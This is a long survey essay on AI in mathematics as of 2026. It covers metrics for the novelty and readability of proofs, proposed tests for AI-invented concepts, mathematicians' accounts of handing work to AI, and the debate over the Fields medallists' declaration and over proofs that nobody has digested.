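*PriorProof* (2026) measures how unusual a proof's route is. Its program finds similar theorems in the version of Mathlib from before the quarter in which the proof appeared. It uses them to estimate how likely such a proof is to use each family of facts, then gives the actual proof a higher score the less probable its choices were. With logarithms to base 2 and no weighting, a family with probability 1/2 would add 1 to the score and one with probability 1/64 would add 6. A pointless detour can also score highly, because it can be unusual too. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) uses probabilities to pick out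 the non-trivial steps in a proof by Claude about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI to read the prose proofs in papers on 38 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. The AI identified the main devices in each proof, searched for earlier versions and graded each device as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. It graded the central device of the Unique Games proof as new, and the one behind the zero-free strip as a combination leaning towards new. Xie found no new theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reshaped parts of modern geometry and number theory.

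These grades are provisional because the AI searched only part of the literature and sometimes relied on what the model had learned in training. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) describes novelty judgements by language models as unstable, though its evidence comes from reviews of machine-learning papers. Xie also lists "rediscovery without citation" as a recurring pattern in the release, which matches what the First Proof referees saw.

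Readability is easier to score. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared correct solutions to 382 competition problems. To measure conciseness, the researchers had a model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing the argument, then divided the original length by the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, and GPT-5.6 Sol was best at following a requested method.

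Most of these qualities were only weakly related to how many problems a model solved. Prompts could improve some of them, but often made the proofs moderately less correct. Petrov and colleagues also scored how easy an argument was to follow, and they warn that simpler proofs may rely on less novel ideas. A test that rewards readability could therefore penalise a proof for introducing an unfamiliar concept.

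### Judging conjectures

A test of conjectures needs a standard for what makes one good. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) scores each conjecture by comparing it with a theorem the testers already have in mind. Many conjectures that are very different from that theorem but not clearly bad get only 0.5 out of 1, so a model scores higher for recovering the expected result than for proposing something interesting and unexpected.

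*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) uses a test with no preset target. An AI referee with a budget of $3.50 looks for evidence that a conjecture is false, already known, easy or a routine variation, and approves it only if it finds none. This removes weak conjectures, but approval is still an AI system's judgment of what deserves a researcher's time.

A mathematician's account in *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) directly compares proving a statement with proposing it. The mathematician had found a lower bound that led to the statement of a new theorem. When asked for lower bounds in specific cases, GPT-6 Astra did not propose this one, but it could prove the bound once it had the statement. ChatGPT then proved the new theorem, using a lemma that Astra had stated itself. This is a single case, but a larger test could follow the same design.

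### What a test of new concepts would need

A test of whether a model can originate concepts has to keep the answers out of its training data, and First Proof's method could be adapted for this. Mathematicians with a useful unpublished definition could submit the examples and questions that led to it but withhold the definition. Referees could not mark a system's proposal by comparing it with the withheld definition, since several definitions may work. In June, three systems gave three different, correct descriptions of the same set of coefficients, and the referees found all of them somewhat unnatural.

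A more objective measure of a new definition is how much easier it makes other problems. Colouring the mutilated chessboard, for example, replaces an enormous search with a proof of a few lines. To measure such an effect, a test could run one prover on the same problems with and without the definition. If the prover solved 12 of 50 problems without the definition and 31 with it, the gain would be 19 problems.

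For a fair test, somebody independent should choose the problems after the system has fixed its definition. Otherwise, the system could build the answers into the definition. The definition should come without lemmas about it, since a lemma might supply most of a proof. The prover without the definition should get as much extra computing time as the system spent finding it.

A small gain would not prove that a concept was poor. Strong provers already invent small definitions, and a prover that works from foundations might not use a helpful one. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with several provers, and people would still have to judge whether the concept clarified anything and check whether it came from the AI or a person. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes the mathematician Bryan Birch's test for machine discovery, which requires the AI to make the discovery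 without human intervention.

Later use by other people is the hardest evidence to fake, but it takes the longest to collect. In an early example, Xie reports using a lemma from OpenAI's proof about circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates to prove a bound for any fixed number of layers. However, Xie reused a lemma, not a definition, and had been looking for something to reuse. Barkeshli and colleagues propose counting citations, but the count would have to separate citations by people from those by AI agents, which can cite their own definitions thousands of times within a single project.

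## How mathematicians share the work with AI, and what they dispute

Whether anyone uses a new proof or definition depends partly on how mathematicians work. Between 2025 and late 2026, AI changed how they work faster than several leading mathematicians had forecast.

### Gowers's forecast of 2000

In 2000 Timothy Gowers predicted that within a century computers would prove theorems well enough to revolutionise pure mathematics completely. He also sketched a conversation, set two to three decades later, between a mathematician and a computer that he described as very helpful "while not doing anything particularly clever" (quoted in Kontorovich 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come*). Przybocki and colleagues recall that Gowers looked forward to a "golden age" in which people would still contribute the deep insights.

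He was right about the timing. In October 2025 Kontorovich found the imagined conversation "eerily similar" to the ones mathematicians were having with chatbots. In April 2026 Przybocki and colleagues wrote that they had automated essentially all the tedious work in their Ramsey project and that the golden age was beginning. A month later a model supplied both the main idea and the details of the unit distance proof, so the period in which computers helped without contributing main ideas was short.

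Gowers had already gone further in *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), where he expected computers to surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades. In *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, he argued that progress would require programs that imitate how people find proofs, and his research group in Cambridge worked on that approach. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he concedes that the group has had to accept the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' phrase for their experience that general methods with enough computing power beat methods modelled on human thinking.

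In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Kevin Buzzard promised to eat his hat if a computer "all by itself" proved an open problem of mainstream interest within ten years. Less than five years later, a model wrote the unit distance proof in one attempt, which probably met his condition.

### From literature searches to whole proofs

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of the US workforce, quotes two mathematicians with three to five years of experience. One called AI "useless at this moment". The other wanted to know whether it could propose anything new instead of solving problems people had set.

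*The Social Proof*, published in December 2025, draws on a year of interviews with 30 mathematicians, from doctoral students to emeritus professors. They had begun to use AI for small chores, such as typesetting handwritten notes, drawing simple diagrams and writing short simulation scripts. They also used it for technical lemmas, statements that a graduate student from a neighbouring field could understand. A model might find the key step in proving such a lemma but then drop a term between one line and the next.

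The interviewees also valued help with literature searches, because different fields use different names for the same idea. Thomas Bitoun had been looking for the source of a conjecture attributed to Jean-Pierre Serre, and the experts he asked could not help. Google's Gemini found the right reference, but its answer also included a made-up one. The interviewees did the early stages of research themselves. Their ideas mostly came from seminar remarks and conversations at a blackboard, and often took weeks or months to develop.

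In the summer of 2025 Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who study the theory of machine learning, handed more of the work to AI. *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026), an article for Amazon Science, describes how they wrote a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of several months. They gave an AI agent the theorem and the idea of the proof in a few informal sentences. One prompt concerned a chain of programs that learn from the same data, each seeing only some of its features. Kearns and Roth believed that if a long enough chain covered all the features, some program in it would quickly reach the best possible linear model. They told the agent that the proof should use the fact that the error keeps falling along the chain.

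The agent turned such sketches into exact definitions, statements and proofs. About a quarter of its proofs were wrong, though Kearns and Roth could often get a correct one by pointing out the mistake. The agent also proved a simple lemma that they had not known, which shortened their argument. They already knew the outline of every proof in that project, but by March 2026 they had written other papers to which AI contributed crucial ideas.

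Understanding AI interviewed over 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026 for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and most used AI cautiously. They most often used it to learn techniques from unfamiliar fields. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student who pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, used AI more heavily than anyone else interviewed. He has it fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts, but only after he has "a picture in my head" of the project and its methods. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), some early users of Google DeepMind's research assistant made new discoveries with it, while others found it less effective.

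### Checking in the Banach space project

Also in July, two researchers reported leaving the proofs entirely to AI. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five problems about Banach spaces, which are spaces of vectors, often infinite-dimensional, with a suitable notion of length. Antonio Acuaviva and two other specialists chose the problems. Nobody suggested lemmas to the model or told it how to use its partial results.

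One problem concerned infinite sequences of vectors of length 1 in an infinite-dimensional complex space. Mathematicians could already choose the vectors so that any two were more than 1 apart, even after multiplying one of them by a complex number of size 1. But these distances might approach 1 along the sequence. The model proved that one can always choose the vectors so that the distances stay above some fixed number greater than 1.

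The model's proofs for four of the problems were essentially correct. It credited a theorem to the wrong source, cited another result imprecisely and described steps that still needed checking as "immediate". The fifth and longest proof had the right structure but only outlined some parts and used terms before defining them. Acuaviva and Acuaviva reorganised it and worked out the missing arguments.

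The mathematicians say that checking proofs, rather than finding them, was one of the project's main bottlenecks. The model wrote two quite different proofs of the theorem about vectors of length 1, and they had thoroughly checked only one by the time of publication. They worked on Banach spaces because they could judge the answers in that field. In another part of the project, a program searched published papers for open questions and attempted them, so people no longer had to choose the problems, though they still had to decide which answers were worth checking.

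The accounts compare as follows.

| When | Who | Given to AI | Kept by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Interviewees in *The Social Proof* | searches, typesetting, short lemmas | finding ideas, deciding what to pursue |
| Summer 2025 | Kearns and Roth | full proofs from sketches | the theorems, the outlines, finding errors |
| July 2026 | Neckrasov | gaps in proofs, reviews of drafts | the plan and the methods |
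| July 2026 | Acuaviva and Acuaviva | whole proofs | most choices of problem, checking, rewriting |
| October 2026 | Klainerman | calculations, examples, working out his suggestions | goals, ideas, judgement |

Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, delegated less of his work to AI in October than the Acuavivas had in July, so the change over time is not steady. How much mathematicians delegate also depends on temperament and on what they want from the work. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) plans to ask a stronger model for complete proofs when he has access to one, then spend his own time identifying the ideas in them and developing those into concepts.

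Most of the evidence on how mathematicians use AI comes from what they choose to report. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) finds rapid growth in substantive AI use in recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, but it can count only the use that authors disclose. Acuaviva and Acuaviva point out that if colleagues value a theorem less because AI helped, authors are worse off for disclosing that help. This matters most to young researchers, whose careers may depend on a few results. The published figures therefore probably understate how much practice has changed.

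### Tao on dividing research into tasks

Terence Tao expects mathematicians to split research into separate jobs. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he notes that mathematicians have always had to frame the problem, plan an approach, carry it out, check it and write it up themselves. In industry and the natural sciences, people specialise in different stages. AI and formal verification could allow the same in mathematics by filling gaps in a team's skills.

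Tao sees a danger in automating only one stage, such as using AI to produce a flood of strategies that nobody tests. He thinks the amount of automation one can usefully apply is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". By that rule, mathematicians can use a lot of automation when proving theorems in Lean, because its kernel checks proofs very strictly, but there is no comparable check on how well a proof is explained.

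Tao addressed that gap in his lecture at the July congress. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he described several stages after a proof is found and verified. People have to evaluate and explain it, other mathematicians have to want to use it, and eventually it may reach a textbook. He said that engineers and physicists use textbooks and will not search through the latest research papers. AI does the early stages well, but a failure to explain the proof can block all the later ones.

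### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint declaration. Tao, one of the signatories, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Within five days the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures.

The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, and that mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. Problems were "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. AI companies now use the problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions, often without isolating the new ideas or citing the work behind them. The signatories say a solution no longer guarantees insight, and they fear that producing solutions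 in bulk "could destroy fertile ground". They also worry about students, who develop their skills on problems chosen for them. They still think AI could deepen mathematical study.

The harm they describe has happened at least once without AI. Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, but he was much less successful at explaining the ideas. He later wrote, in an essay that Understanding AI quotes, that other mathematicians left the field and it died. David Bessis had a similar experience with what he considers his best theorem. He announced it in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote it up, hoping that a younger mathematician would develop it, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive to do so.

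Klainerman reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the declaration, said OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field of research. Duminil-Copin said this within days of the release, whereas Thurston could describe what had followed. It is too early to know whether mathematicians will leave the fields that AI has entered.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto offers the strongest reply. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, he imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any answer. He thinks mathematicians there would be "unbelievably excited" and would get to work at once, because they would still want to understand the answers. Because his reply depends on the guides, it applies to a future AI that explains well, whereas the signatories are complaining about systems that publish proofs few people can follow.

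In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), postdoctoral researcher Levent Doğan faults the declaration for not proposing a different reward system, which he had hoped 25 Fields medallists would do. He agrees that understanding is the goal, but notes that universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades. It would be strange, he writes, to build such institutions and then blame machines for being efficient at what those institutions reward.

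### Why Gowers did not sign

Gowers shares much of the signatories' concern. He had earlier warned of a vastly larger literature with "no corresponding community of human experts", so that most of mathematics would resemble old papers that nobody reads. He has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, and says the company has never paid him.

He also agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by taking the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

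```
cubes                  0    1    8    27    64
differences              1    7    19    37
second differences         6    12    18
third differences             6     6
```

He found that nth powers always lead to a constant row equal to n!, which is 6 for cubes. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand the topic much better when a teacher later covered it. Kearns and Roth share this concern and suggest requiring young researchers to write some papers "the old-fashioned way", even when AI would be faster.

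Gowers's main objection is that the declaration ranks understanding above solving problems for everybody. He had discussed this difference of temperament in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from about 25 years earlier, which asks readers which of two statements they prefer:

- "The point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better."
- "The point of understanding mathematics is to become better able to solve problems."

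Most mathematicians see some truth in both, but theory-builders lean towards the first and problem-solvers towards the second. Gowers did not want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their attitude was wrong.

His old essay also explains how a solution to an isolated problem can carry understanding. Suppose that one joins every pair of points in a set by a red or a blue line. How many points can there be without four of them having all their joins in one colour? Erdős's method is to choose each colour at random. For six points the calculation is

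```
ways to choose four of the six points          15
chance that their six joins share one colour   2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32
expected number of one-colour sets             15 × 1/32 = 15/32
```

The expected number is below 1, so at least one colouring must have no such set. The argument is short, and Gowers writes that it became famous because it opened the way for probabilistic arguments throughout combinatorics. Mathematicians remember the general principle that if the best example of something ought to be evenly spread out, it is worth trying a random one.

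Gowers defends problem-solving by arguing that people can compress a good proof into two or three ideas and reuse them. A long AI proof that nobody has compressed does not meet that standard either. He and the signatories disagree about which goal should come first, but both goals need proofs that people can digest.

### The cost of undigested proofs

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the later work that a quick, messy solution creates. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn applies it to AI proofs. He finds current models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs may contain important new ideas among elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications, and going through one carefully can be "exceptionally unpleasant and time-consuming". Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing a result than for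 discovering it, though he expects this to change.

Cohn does not mind when somebody else solves a problem first. He had tried for years to solve the problem that won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal, and he calls her solution a clear gain for everyone, himself included, because it opened up work to which he could contribute. He contrasts this with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of numbers. Even if the proof is valid, it has had much less influence than one would hope, because the wider community has not been able to understand it.

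AI may be able to help make proofs easier to understand. Acuaviva and Acuaviva noticed in July that the newest models already wrote more clearly than the one they had used. Claude also helped to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days, but the shorter version was still code, and people also needed a readable account.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. He argues in Proofs and Prompts that what counts as understanding has always changed, as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and then to computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, which no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested.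 Nguyen therefore sees a formally verified AI proof as another reliable tool to build on, and compares the loss of old skills to the effect of satellite navigation.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva supply an answer in their own comparison with software. Programmers often work on systems whose designers have left, but somebody once knew why each part was there. With AI-written code, possibly nobody ever did. The classification differs in the same way from a proof that appears whole, because people wrote it piece by piece. The comparison with navigation is also weak, because a driver needs only the position. Cohn argues that answers in mathematics are rarely useful by themselves, since people without the relevant understanding often ask the wrong question.

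Events since September support Nguyen's expectation that groups of mathematicians will work out what AI proofs mean. Jack Thorne was lecturing on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within two weeks of its release. But the hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release will not attract as much attention.

### DeMillo and Lipton on mass-produced proofs

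In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using its proof. They concluded that computer checks of programs could not earn the same trust because the checks are long and unreadable. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to the October release, which they call "industrial pollution".

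DeMillo and Lipton begin with definitions. Leonhard Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 seemed proved, but his idea of a polyhedron did not exclude a cube with a hollow inside, for which the total is 4. Mathematicians took another century to settle on a good definition. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes when they translate a conjecture into code, and expect people to spend days checking what each system has proved. Errors in AI formalisations show that this risk is real, but it is much smaller for a statement that takes a few lines and uses only Mathlib's definitions, which many people have examined.

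They also ask how to verify the proof checker itself, and note that Nanoda, an independent checker, missed the error behind the Collatz "disproof" just as Lean's kernel did. A single false result in a shared library could undermine everything built on it. Additional kernels reduce this risk but don't remove it, since they may miss the same errors. But computers also make it easier to recover, because a repaired kernel can recheck all of Mathlib in minutes, while people could not reread a literature of that size.

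DeMillo and Lipton go too far in predicting that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems. Several kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same month.

DeMillo and Lipton's objection about usefulness holds up better. They argue that a proof nobody can read conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, whereas a proof is valuable when other people can use its techniques on different problems. One answer is that a single bit can matter a great deal. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a verified proof of the hypothesis would make all of them unconditional. They reply that those theorems already contained the interesting mathematics, and that nobody systematically goes back to remove the "if". That is a good argument about insight, but it does not help someone who needs to know whether a result is true.

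Their proposed test is practical. The American Mathematical Society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts for short talks at its meetings, so a company could submit an abstract about one result and send a person to explain it and answer questions. Levent Alpöge, who admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the Riemann hypothesis proof, might have struggled to do this. Thorne's lecture came closer to what they ask for, although Thorne had not produced the proof.

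Later commentators accept only part of the 1979 argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that the argument was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the process would lead. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help in formally checking a central theorem of his own that he was unsure about. Volunteers finished in July 2022, and the machine check gave him confidence that human reading had not. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) keeps the claim that trust comes from readers. This claim matters more now that the number of verified results no longer depends on how many people are willing to produce them. Scholze, who had benefited from formal checking, also signed the September declaration.

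### Whether concepts stay with people

Many mathematicians expect to keep the work of inventing concepts. Bessis gives the example of a theorem that was easy to state and prove once he had taken a dozen or so classical papers in a specialised part of group theory and replaced their axioms with slightly more general ones. The hard part for him was sensing that something like the theorem should be true and finding a framework in which to express it.

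Other people then used the framework, which ended up in a 700-page book. Bessis used one of its definitions to settle a classical conjecture about groups generated by reflections. Settling the conjecture made his reputation, though he thinks more highly of the definitions. He jokes that by the profession's unwritten rules "definitions are worth zero points". If he is right about where the difficulty lies, a program that can prove any well-stated theorem would still leave the hardest work undone. His example does not show that a program could never do that work too. A system that can read a dozen papers might be well suited to noticing that they would all still hold under weaker axioms.

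Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and signed the declaration, told Understanding AI that mathematicians will supply new theories while AI does "some of the technical details". He added that mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI improves. Jordan Ellenberg similarly predicted in 2014 that people would reclassify whatever computers took over as mere computation. Such redefinition makes Deng's forecast hard to test, because any concept an AI produced could later be called a technical detail.

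Tao's July lecture gives the view some support. He said that a large part of AI's success comes from the fact that "for centuries, we've been building these canonical definitions". Models learn from mature theories and textbooks that people wrote. If that is so, progress may slow in subjects where the definitions are missing or poor. In the Euclid study, the models tended to argue from foundations, which suggests that they do not yet make full use of the concepts they have. But human mathematicians also learn from textbooks, and relying on earlier concepts does not prevent anyone from adding new ones.

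Jacob Tsimerman, another of the 2026 medallists, predicts the opposite. According to Understanding AI, he announced on 23 July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Klainerman reports that in his congress lecture, Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose new conjectures and "insightful definitions" as well as proofs. When Understanding AI asked him about the belief that AI cannot build theories, he answered that people had once said it would never do mathematics, and later that it would manage contests but never research.

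Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible and gives two main reasons for doubting it. First, AI systems improve in training by pursuing an objective that people have set, such as predicting the next word, and he asks what the objective would be for discovering algebra or calculus. Library learning does have an objective for choosing definitions, but that objective doesn't account for their future uses.

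Klainerman's other reason is that published texts contain only finished ideas, so a model cannot learn from the mental pictures and half-formed intuitions that came first. This explains why inventing concepts might be harder to learn than proving theorems. Yet textbooks also leave out most of the false starts behind a proof. Models learned to find proofs anyway, partly by trial and error with a checker, but nobody has a comparable checker for concepts.

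Klainerman uses two results about equations to illustrate what he thinks is at stake. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five or more. Évariste Galois then explained which equations can be solved this way by studying the symmetries among their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. Klainerman hopes that AI will do more of the work that resembles Abel's, freeing people to do work like Galois's.

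Tsimerman extrapolates from a trend but does not explain how a model would come to judge which definitions are worth having. Klainerman identifies a real obstacle but gives no reason to think it is permanent. Greg Burnham, who designs mathematical tests for AI at the research group Epoch AI, told Understanding AI in the summer that the evidence so far fitted either outcome. Klainerman also objects that such forecasts demoralise young mathematicians, which may be a reason to make them carefully but does not affect whether they are correct.
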